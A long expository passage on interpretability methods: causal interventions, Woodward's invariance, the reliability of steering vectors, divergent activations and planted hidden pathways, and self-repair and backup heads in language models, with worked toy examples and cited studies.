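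This seems to me the most useful result for anyone who wants to keep the method, because new names separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, without any assumption about how the model encodes information. But the test covered only one algorithm, so it remains unclear whether new inputs would also separate two algorithms that both solve the task.

Geiger and colleagues appeal to generalization in their reply to the theorem. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the mapping is bizarre, because the mapping lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts, and they see nothing wrong with this on a purely interventionist view. But they don't think every such claim explains much. For example, if we say that a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces is comparing "same" with "same", we expect the child to cope with pairs of arrows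 too. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that using linear mappings to find an algorithm's variables helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

### Accepting several descriptions

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a network to have a single correct set of high-level variables. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. If several explanations of a network all let us predict and control it, a pragmatist can use whichever is convenient.

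This is reasonable when the descriptions agree about every edit that matters, as the three algorithms for the copying adder do. Each correctly summarizes a finer description, in which the output unit adds three separate numbers. The finer description also covers edits that the summaries leave out, such as changing x alone. The only mistake would be to say that the network adds x and y *first*. When two descriptions predict different results for some edit, they aren't equivalent, and the researcher should make that edit.

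Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal justification for any component it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, since having one extra unit is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### "A goal variable at this site"

Suppose a researcher claims that a grid agent has a goal variable in a certain layer. The simple model might be

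Move = the direction from Position to Target

and the claim is that some mapping connects Target to that layer's activations. By itself this says very little, because with a flexible enough mapping it could be true of an agent with random weights. It becomes informative once the researcher says what kind of mapping they allowed, which inputs they fitted it on, and how it did with targets and grids it had never seen. An untrained copy of the agent should score much lower under the same procedure.

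The simple model should also be tested against alternatives, such as the layer encoding only the next move. One test uses a base run in which the agent is in column 5 with its target in column 8, and a source run in which it is in column 1 with its target in column 3. The agent moves right in both. After patching from the source run into the base run, the agent should move left, towards column 3, if the patch carries over the target, but should still move right if it carries over only the move.

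Even a perfect score wouldn't show that this is the agent's only goal variable. Méloux and colleagues found the same gate in two different neurons, and other sites in the agent might pass equally well. The experiment can support the claim that this layer contains an encoding of the target that we can use to redirect the agent. To show that the goal is stored only in this layer, we would also have to search the other sites.

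The label Target is a further assumption, because the variable could represent the agent's goal or, as with the internal map described earlier, only its belief about where the goal is. Both readings predict the same moves after every patch in this experiment, so they get the same interchange intervention accuracy. To tell them apart, the researcher needs a simple model with separate variables for goals and beliefs, and situations in which changing one has a different effect from changing the other.

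## Invariance: how far the effect of an edit holds

A patching experiment on a grid agent uses particular grids, targets and layers, and its result may not hold for others. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, calls a relation invariant if it stays the same while other things change. The changes that matter for explanation are interventions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" remains true when the weather changes, as most statements do, but putting a penny in the pocket doesn't turn it into a dime. Being in the pocket therefore doesn't explain why the coins are dimes.

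Woodward's other main example is an equation for the height of a plant:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + other influences

If this equation describes causes, an extra litre of water should make the plant taller by a₁. That may be true for modest amounts of water, but not for a flood or if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C. Woodward thinks we can still use the equation to explain a plant's height within the range where it holds, even if we can't say exactly where that range ends. Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges, also has limits. It breaks down at very small distances, where quantum effects become important. It holds over a far wider range than the plant equation, but Woodward regards this as a difference of degree.

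Invariance is therefore relative to a range of changes, but we can sometimes still rank two relations by how invariant they are. In the earlier toy network, Y = X + 3M still holds when someone sets M, but the shortcut Y = 7X does not. So Y = X + 3M is more invariant, and for Woodward it gives the deeper explanation.

For an edit to a neural network, the ranges to check are the inputs, the size of the edit, and the internal states it produces. The effect can hold across one range but not another. For example, a small steering vector might work on every kind of prompt but produce gibberish when scaled up.

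### Steering on new prompts

Steering vectors often work on average but not on every prompt. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and reports that the effects vary between questions and sometimes go in the wrong direction. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, cite a 2024 result by Tan and colleagues that standard steering vectors push behaviour in the wrong direction on 30–50% of inputs. In their own experiments on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the vector had the wrong sign in most layers for three of four tasks.

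An average effect can hide the fact that an edit has opposite effects on different prompts. If a vector raises the score for some behaviour by 3 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average effect is a rise of 1.5. That average is correct for the whole set of prompts, but it gives the wrong direction of change for 30% of them.

Some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which, using six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor compares the two groups of examples that produced the vector:

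(squared length of the steering vector) / (total variance of the activations within the two groups)

This ratio is high when the groups are far apart and each is tightly packed. It correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked on held-out questions.

To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from feature directions they had chosen. The ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how well the steering vector matched the true direction, but not with how much the features overlapped. That suggests steering fails because researchers haven't found the right direction, not because of superposition itself. However, the artificial data guaranteed that a right direction existed. Braun suspects that the unreliable behaviours don't have one, because the model encodes them non-linearly. He also found that seven styles of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions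 but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

### Circuits on new prompts

Researchers looking for the circuit behind a task usually average over many prompts, assuming that the model has one circuit for the task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this assumption on small models. One task was subject–verb agreement, where "The book on the table" takes a singular verb and "The books on the table" a plural one. They wrote 1,000 prompts from several templates, found the circuit for each prompt separately, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

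In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped a lot within each group, but there was almost no overlap between the groups. In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt and patched it on another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs.

Wu and colleagues hoped that sparse models, which are trained to have few non-zero weights, might use the same circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks, and for one of the tasks the increase was similar. The models may have been reusing the same few neurons for unrelated tasks. They conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

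However, the effect of an edit can be more stable than the circuit, or list of connections, behind it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from circuits, which it finds by contrasting prompts that show a behaviour with prompts that don't. When it changed only these prompts on a toxicity task, the overlap between the old and new circuits fell to as little as 0.07, but the vectors still pointed in similar directions and had similar effects. On a task about sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, the method could not find anything useful when the contrasting prompts lacked the right multiple-choice format.

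Researchers can also select for stable circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that leaves out units whose place in a circuit is sensitive to changes in the data. In image classifiers, the method generally found more similar circuits when researchers repeated the search on unusual images of the same objects.

Joshi and colleagues suggest wording conclusions to match the evidence. If a researcher makes a model refuse requests by changing its activations, the experiment supports the claim that this change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

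### The size of the edit

A larger dose of steering is not always a stronger version of a smaller one. Suppose a model is about to describe someone's mood, and a steering vector for happiness adds α to the score for "happy" and 2α to the score for "ecstatic", where α is the strength. The probabilities might change like this:

| Strength α | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
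| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

As steering strength increases, "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, because the word most strongly associated with the steering vector eventually displaces all others. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that most words follow this pattern in a simplified model, and check their predictions on eleven real models. Words that belong to the target concept peak at higher strengths than words that don't, so there is a useful range in which the concept is prominent and the text is still varied. But the peak depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for all prompts.

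Affecting a wider range of inputs can also require a larger edit, which may fall outside the range where the relation holds. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts hardly responded to steering at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the model's preferences on nearly all of them, but the completions were often incoherent or off-topic. The relation between the vector and the behaviour had broken down, as the plant equation does in a flood.

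### Leaving the natural range

The results of an edit can also depend on whether the network ever reaches the resulting state on its own. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested how well twelve circuits reproduced the model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit was either patched or set to zero. Every circuit scored at least 0.91 out of 1 under patching, but the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1 under zeroing. Patching supplies activations that the model computed on some prompt, whereas there may be no prompt that makes a whole set of components output zero.

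But patching can produce unnatural states too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a layer of two activations. Suppose that for inputs of a certain class, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take two points on its edge:

- source = c + (r, 0)
- target = c + (0, r)

Now patch the first activation from the source into the target. The result is c + (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

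√(r² + r²) = r√2

which is about 1.41r. Both runs were natural, but the patched state is outside the disc.

If the source is c + (u₁, u₂) and the target is c + (v₁, v₂), the patched point lies outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r². If we pick both points uniformly at random from the disc, this happens about 9% of the time.

Grant and colleagues then ask what shape the region of natural activations must have for patching never to produce a point outside it. A researcher who patches one coordinate at a time, each from a different natural run, can build any combination of the values that the coordinates take separately, so the region must already contain every such combination. The only convex regions that do are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Natural activations are very unlikely to fill such a box, because a network's units tend to vary together. Replacing a layer's whole vector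 at one position avoids the problem at that position, but the new vector may never naturally occur alongside the unpatched activations at other positions.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tried adding an average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching along directions from distributed alignment search. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation would. They add that this doesn't make conclusions from these methods wrong.

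### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state doesn't undermine a conclusion if what is unnatural about it doesn't affect the rest of the network. For example, if the next step computes A − B from two activations, adding 3 to both leaves the result unchanged, even if no input makes both that large. More generally, if the next step multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix W, adding v to h has no effect on the result when Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh.

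Whether an edit is harmless depends on the claim. Adding 3 to both activations is harmless to a claim about A − B, but not to a claim about how much A contributes by itself, because that contribution rises by 3. A researcher may make such an edit deliberately, to check that it doesn't change the network's output.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a route through the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example has four activations, a, b, c and d, which feed three units:

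- U₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- U₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- U₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network puts an input in class A if the sum of the units is positive, and in class B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs. A researcher subtracts the average class B activations from the average class A activations, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this vector to each class B input.

| Input | (a, b, c, d) | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | Sum |
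|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit works on both class B inputs. On the second, it works through U₁, which the network also uses for a natural class A input. On the first, it works only through U₃, which is zero on every natural input. Someone who looked only at the final answer couldn't tell the two cases apart. If we move the first edited vector to the nearest mixture of natural class A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are zero and the edit no longer works.

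A hidden pathway can also do damage that appears only later. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number k that depends on the context. The scores are U₁ + U₂ + 0.5U₃ for A, a constant 0.25 for B, and U₃ + k − 1 for C. On natural inputs U₃ is zero, so C can't win unless k is above 1.25. After the edit to the first class B input, U₃ is 0.5 and C wins whenever k is above 0.75. A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts where k was small would see the intended answer every time.

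### The dispute over dormant subspaces

The idea that an edit might succeed through an unused route dates from 2023, when Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching along a single direction can produce what they called an interpretability illusion. According to Grant and colleagues, the patch combines a direction that later layers ignore with a dormant direction that affects the output but doesn't vary between inputs.

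For example, a simple network could have three activations, A, C and D. A and C are 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and D is always 0. The output is C + 2D, and a positive output means a plural verb. The output therefore depends on C but not on A.

Suppose a researcher patches along the direction that mixes A and D equally. Going from a singular prompt to a plural one changes A by 2 and D by 0. The patch adds half of that difference to each activation, so in the patched singular run A rises from −1 to 0 and D from 0 to 1. The output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, and the model produces a plural verb. The patch works equally well from plural to singular, so its interchange intervention accuracy is perfect, even though it doesn't change C. Patching A alone would not have changed the output, and neither would patching D alone, because D is 0 in both runs.

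Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, including several developers of distributed alignment search, replied in 2024, disputing how often such cases arise in practice. Information about a variable may be spread over more directions than researchers expect, so an edit that succeeds in a surprising place could still use the model's own mechanism. The dispute was hard to settle because nobody could be certain which successful edits in a real network did so.

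### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by themselves adding hidden pathways to real models. They used GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The two tasks were subject–verb agreement and pronoun choice. In the pronoun task, for example, "The king from Paris said that" should be followed by "he".

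Each planted unit computes

activation = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any of their prompts. The unit is therefore zero on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. But an edit that pushes x far enough along u switches the unit on, and it then changes the model's preference between the two answers.

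Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time and varied where the output went. In some versions it came from new units or went into one existing neuron, and in others it went into 64 neurons. In the hardest version, "in-range", it went into 128 neurons, and they limited each neuron to values it takes naturally, so only the combination of values was new.

They ran 1,405,500 interventions in all. They could tell which successes were genuine by switching off the planted pathways. If an edit produced the predicted answer but the answer changed back when the pathways were off, they counted it as a success by the wrong mechanism.

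#### Distance from natural activations

Two common measures of an edit's distance from natural activations did not reliably identify these false successes. One is the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the other is the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations. Liu and Chen scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, the two measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Neither scored above 0.62 on either task.

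The false successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen argue that this happens because a planted pathway lets a small push change the answer, while the model's own mechanism may need a large one. A more elaborate test that Grant and colleagues had proposed did better in some cases, but its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

#### Clamping the later layers

What worked much better was a test of what happens after the edit. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later MLP neuron over natural runs with the same answer. Then they repeated the edited run while forcing every one of those neurons to stay within its range, and calculated

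(preference for the answer − preference after clamping) / (typical preference in natural runs)

counting negative values as zero. Suppose an edit makes a model prefer "she" to "he" by 4 points, and a typical natural preference is 3. If clamping reduces the 4 to 0.5, the result is 3.5/3, or about 1.2, and the answer depended heavily on unnatural activity. If the preference stays at 4, the result is 0.

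This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model for the pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. The high scores are partly by design, since clamping a new unit that is always zero amounts to switching it off. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real test, where clamping scored only 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models.

An extra step that first moves each later layer's activations towards nearby natural combinations raised the scores for in-range pathways to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On Qwen's pronoun task, the score was 0.48, no better than guessing. So there is still no reliable way to detect a hidden pathway made of individually normal activations.

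#### Searching for an edit that works

Methods that search for a successful edit are especially likely to find a hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on the pronoun task in models with the easier kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. On the agreement task, which has a stronger natural signal, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17–76% in the larger models.

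They then excluded the directions that carried most of the natural variation, along with the direction an ordinary search had found. The search still succeeded on 8–26% of pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways. High interchange intervention accuracy on such a model is therefore poor evidence about the model's own mechanism.

On the pronoun task in GPT-2, nearly all of the search's successes were pathway-driven. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5% and lowered accuracy slightly. But the penalty didn't fix the restricted search, whose remaining successes were still almost all false.

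### How common are hidden pathways?

To find out how often such pathways occur naturally, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same four models without planted units and counted the successful edits that scored above 1. For ordinary patching, average-difference vectors and distributed alignment search, these edits made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

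When the restricted search excluded only one main direction and the ordinary search's direction, it succeeded on 24–33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. This fits the reply by Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, since the genuine signal seems to extend beyond the obvious directions. In Qwen, however, about 30% of the successes on the agreement task scored above 1. All of them came from edits at the last token and involved neurons that are normally active but had gone outside their usual range.

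Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may react to the clamping itself. There are also few of these cases because the restricted search rarely succeeded in Qwen. The 30% is 49 of 154 cases in one setting and 47 of 155 in another.

The low figures for ordinary edits are only partly reassuring. When Liu and Chen ran the same check on models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of false successes from the easier kinds of pathway but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. The check also covered only MLP neurons at the last position, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention. All four models are much smaller than today's leading ones. The results suggest that ordinary patching on simple grammatical tasks seldom relies on neurons in extreme states, but it is still unknown whether it relies on unusual combinations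 of normal states.

### When the mechanism matters

In the network whose output is C + 2D, D is a cause of the output by Woodward's definition, and an experiment that sets D to 1 shows this. But D can't explain why the network treats singular and plural subjects differently, because D is 0 for both. An edit can thus be a proper intervention and produce the predicted behaviour without revealing anything about how the network normally produces that behaviour.

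For some purposes this doesn't matter. An artificial pacemaker keeps a heart beating without using the heart's own pacemaker cells. Likewise, a steering vector that works through a hidden pathway may be good enough if someone only wants a model to stop insulting people. Liu and Chen accept that unnatural activity may be fine when the claim is only that an edit is enough to control a behaviour.

An edit also has to keep working on new inputs, and this may be less likely if it puts the network in an unnatural state. In an artificial classification task, Grant and colleagues learned edits on some classes and tested them on others. The further the edits had moved activations from their natural distribution during training, the worse they transferred, and this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in the results. Grant and colleagues could reduce the distance by adding a training penalty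 that kept the edited activations close to natural ones with the same intended values.

The natural mechanism matters a great deal for the claim that an edit changed a model's goal, because that claim is about the state that normally directs the model's actions. If an edit sends a grid agent to a new target through a hidden pathway, the agent's usual encoding of its target may be unchanged. The agent could then return to its old target on any grid where the hidden pathway stays inactive, and a test on a narrow range of grids would not reveal this.

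## Self-repair and backup pathways

An edit can leave behaviour unchanged because other parts of the network make up for it. Suppose a component A produces the right answer, and a backup B fills in when A is missing:

B = max(0, 1 − A)
Y = A + B

In an ordinary run, A is 1, so B is 0 and Y is 1. If a researcher ablates A by setting it to 0, B rises to 1 and Y stays at 1. The total effect of the ablation is the change in Y when other variables are free to respond, which here is zero. The direct effect is the change in Y when the other variables keep their values from the ordinary run. If B is held at 0 while A is set to 0, Y falls from 1 to 0. In Woodward's terms, A is a direct cause of Y but not a total cause, like the processor whose heat the cooling system exactly cancels.

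Real backups are usually weaker than this. With B = 0.7 × max(0, 1 − A), removing A lowers Y from 1 to 0.7. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect, which here is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7.

A brake, meaning a component that cancels part of another's contribution, can produce the same measurements as a backup. Suppose B = −0.7A, so that Y is 0.3 in an ordinary run. Removing A also removes the brake, and Y falls to 0. The total effect is again −0.3, the direct effect is −1, and self-repair is 0.7. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to look at B before the ablation, when the backup contributes nothing and the brake contributes −0.7.

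### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair when two ways of measuring a layer's importance disagreed. They ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, through a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured each layer's direct effect as the amount its output added to the score of the model's top answer. They measured its total effect as the drop in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

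McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing a layer might also break later ones, but in most layers it was smaller. When they ablated the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 began to contribute much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named the increased contribution of a later attention layer the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

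Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup components. But this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would also favor backups, though they stress that this is a conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in single attention heads, using ordinary text and several families of models. Many heads in later layers showed it on average, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. The model's prediction sometimes improved when they removed a head that had been helping.

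Part of the repair came from normalization, which happens even when no attention or MLP layer follows the ablated head. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual vector, so normalization boosts what is left. If S and S′ are the numbers the network divides by before and after the ablation, the change in the right answer's score is

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

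Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% difference in length offsets 0.19 of the head's 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they consider the estimate rough because the ratios are noisy.

They also found single neurons with a suppressing effect. In Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Which neurons compensated depended on the prompt.

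### Backups and counterweights

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. The model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads called name movers copy that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads compensated for much of the loss, and their combined contribution roughly tripled. Removing the name movers while freezing these eight heads at their original outputs lowered the preference by a further 0.57.

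Removing a perfect backup from the intact network has no more effect than removing a head that does nothing, which makes the backup hard to find. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head with and without the name movers present, then rank heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are gone. In the first toy example, removing B changes nothing while A is 1 but lowers Y by 1 once A is removed. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The growth in a head's effect usually correlated positively with the repair it carried out,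 but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Deleting a component can't show how its backup responds to smaller changes in that component. If Y = A + B, for example, the backup B could be max(0, 1 − A), or it could be 1 whenever A is below 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Both backups keep Y at 1 when A is 0, but when A is set to 0.5, the first gives Y = 1 and the second gives Y = 0.5.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used such intermediate settings to test four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much later units contributed to the verdict at each step. Their equation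 for a unit's contribution is

E = own + γλ

where λ is 1 at the neuron's natural value, 0 halfway between the two values and −1 at the opposite value. "Own" is what the unit contributes at the halfway point, and γ is a fixed slope. If own is 0.5 and γ is −2, the unit contributes −1.5 in an ordinary run, 0.5 at the halfway point and 2.5 after a full swap.

Of the 81 units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the units with negative slopes counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the contributions at two new settings with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. They conclude that self-repair is a fixed response that already exists before ablation, and that ablation only makes it visible.

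They also reexamined the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the equation, all with negative slopes. This seems at odds with the idea of a dormant backup, but a head can help a little in ordinary runs and help more as another head's signal weakens. According to Gong and colleagues' figures, the eight backups were already contributing before anyone removed the name movers.

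Normalization mattered much less in these experiments than in Rushing and Nanda's. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to it, and Gong and colleagues found that the backups kept about 80% of their growth when normalization was frozen. The difference may be partly due to the type of edit, since swapping in a value from a matched statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual vector. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of question and read the answer at one token, so the linear relationships they found may not hold for longer or more varied tasks.

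Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nobody has edited anything. The effect was absent at the start of training and grew as training continued. When they doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes supplied part of what was missing. They suggest that a layer writes several possible readings of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they haven't tested this. The effect can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2, which has well-documented backups, is one of the families in which they didn't find it.

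### Does self-repair violate modularity?

Geneticists often study a gene by deleting it, and sometimes the organism seems hardly affected. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argues that networks of genes can reorganise after a deletion. If the remaining genes then work by different rules, the network violates modularity, which requires that one mechanism can be removed without changing the others. Gong and colleagues use similar language about transformers, writing that causal responsibility "reorganizes" after a circuit fails.

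But in the toy example, the equation B = max(0, 1 − A) holds both before and after the ablation. The value of B changes, as expected, because A is one of its causes. Likewise, ablating a head in a transformer changes the inputs to later layers but not the equations of those layers. Self-repair masks the head's total effect without removing its direct effect.

Self-repair therefore doesn't violate modularity at the level of activations. This would hold even if Ahmad and colleagues were wrong about the straight lines, because a backup that switches on at a threshold also follows an unchanged equation.

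Mitchell's point does apply to simplified models of a network. Suppose a researcher studies only ordinary runs, in which A is always 1, and concludes that Y = A + B and B = 0. When someone ablates A, B becomes 1, so the equation for B fails even though nobody intervened on B. The simplified model isn't modular because it omits the arrow from A to B. A circuit drawn from the intact network alone can easily have gaps like this.

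A network can also reorganise in Mitchell's sense if its weights change. An animal that lacks a gene from conception can adjust throughout its development. The closest equivalent would be to remove an attention head and then continue training, which would change the equations for the other components. An ablation during a single run leaves the weights fixed, so the network cannot reorganise in this way.

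Self-repair raises a different problem for high-level variables, because an edit may not set the variable at all. For example, removing the three name movers doesn't set the variable "which name the model has picked out as the answer" to "none", because the backups can still compute the name from the prompt. Woodward requires an intervention to make its target stop depending on its other causes, and this edit doesn't. Deleting a goal's encoding in one layer could fail in the same way if later layers rebuild it from the instructions. If the behaviour then stayed the same, that wouldn't show that the goal was irrelevant to it, or that the layer hadn't encoded the goal.

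### Causes that ablation misses

Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who ablate one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. He uses a standard example of overdetermination, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have been enough to break it. If only one of them hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken. He expects the problem to be common in neural networks, where many neurons have similar effects.

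Backup heads are a slightly different case, which philosophers call preemption. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken a moment later. The usual remedy is to hold other variables fixed, but the right value to hold them at differs between the two cases. With preemption, holding the backup B at its actual value of 0 reveals the direct effect of A, and Gong and colleagues did much the same when they froze the eight heads. This doesn't work with overdetermination. Suppose Y = max(A₁, A₂) and both causes are 1. If A₂ is held at its actual value, removing A₁ still doesn't change Y. A researcher has to hold A₂ at 0 instead, which means ablating both. Woodward's definition of a direct cause allows this, since it doesn't require the other variables to stay at their actual values.

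The difficulty is knowing which components to ablate together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Mueller suggests building up sets one component at a time instead of testing every combination. He also recommends activating components that are normally inactive, to see whether this produces the behaviour.

Restoring a component can reveal a cause that removing it would miss, but the reverse is also true. Suppose both causes are 1 in a normal run and 0 in a run on some other prompt. The table shows how much Y changes when a researcher removes A₁ from the normal run, or patches it into the other run:

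| | Remove A₁ | Restore A₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Either cause is enough: Y = max(A₁, A₂) | 0 | 1 |
| Both causes are needed: Y = min(A₁, A₂) | 1 | 0 |

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the first score minus the second an interaction effect, because it measures how much A₁'s influence depends on the rest of the network. It is −1 in the first row and +1 in the second. In GPT-2 small, researchers who only remove components miss the backup name movers because of negative interactions. Restoring components instead gives near-zero scores to some heads that matter only when others are active. On the same name-copying task in GPT-2 medium, the two methods' rankings had a correlation of only 0.15.

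### The hiker and the boulder

Mueller also warns that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. In a chain of causes, C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder, since the hiker would have been fine without it.

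In equations, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Duck = Boulder
Survive = 0 if Boulder is 1 and Duck is 0, otherwise 1

Removing the boulder has no total effect on survival, because the danger and the ducking disappear together. The boulder's direct effect depends on the value at which we hold Duck. If we hold it at 0, the boulder kills the hiker, but if we hold it at 1, the boulder makes no difference.

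If one attention head affects a second, and the second affects the answer, it doesn't follow that the first affects the answer. Mueller thinks the inference is much safer when all of the first component's effects have to pass through the second, as they would if the second were the entire residual stream. Neurons and heads seldom form such a bottleneck.

Keeping only the components that change the final answer can leave out much of the explanation. An earlier study of Pythia-70M had found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but nothing in the circuit explained what activated it. Mueller looked for components that affected this feature, whether or not they affected the answer. He found features that respond to particular numbers in the first layer, to sequences of numbers in the second, and to increasing sequences in the third. He recommends reading each arrow in a circuit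 as a claim about only the two components it joins.

### When a model reacts to steering

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering vectors often need to be very strong because the next layer cancels part of what the researcher adds. In their experiments, this cancellation began to weaken once a layer's output was more than twice its normal size.

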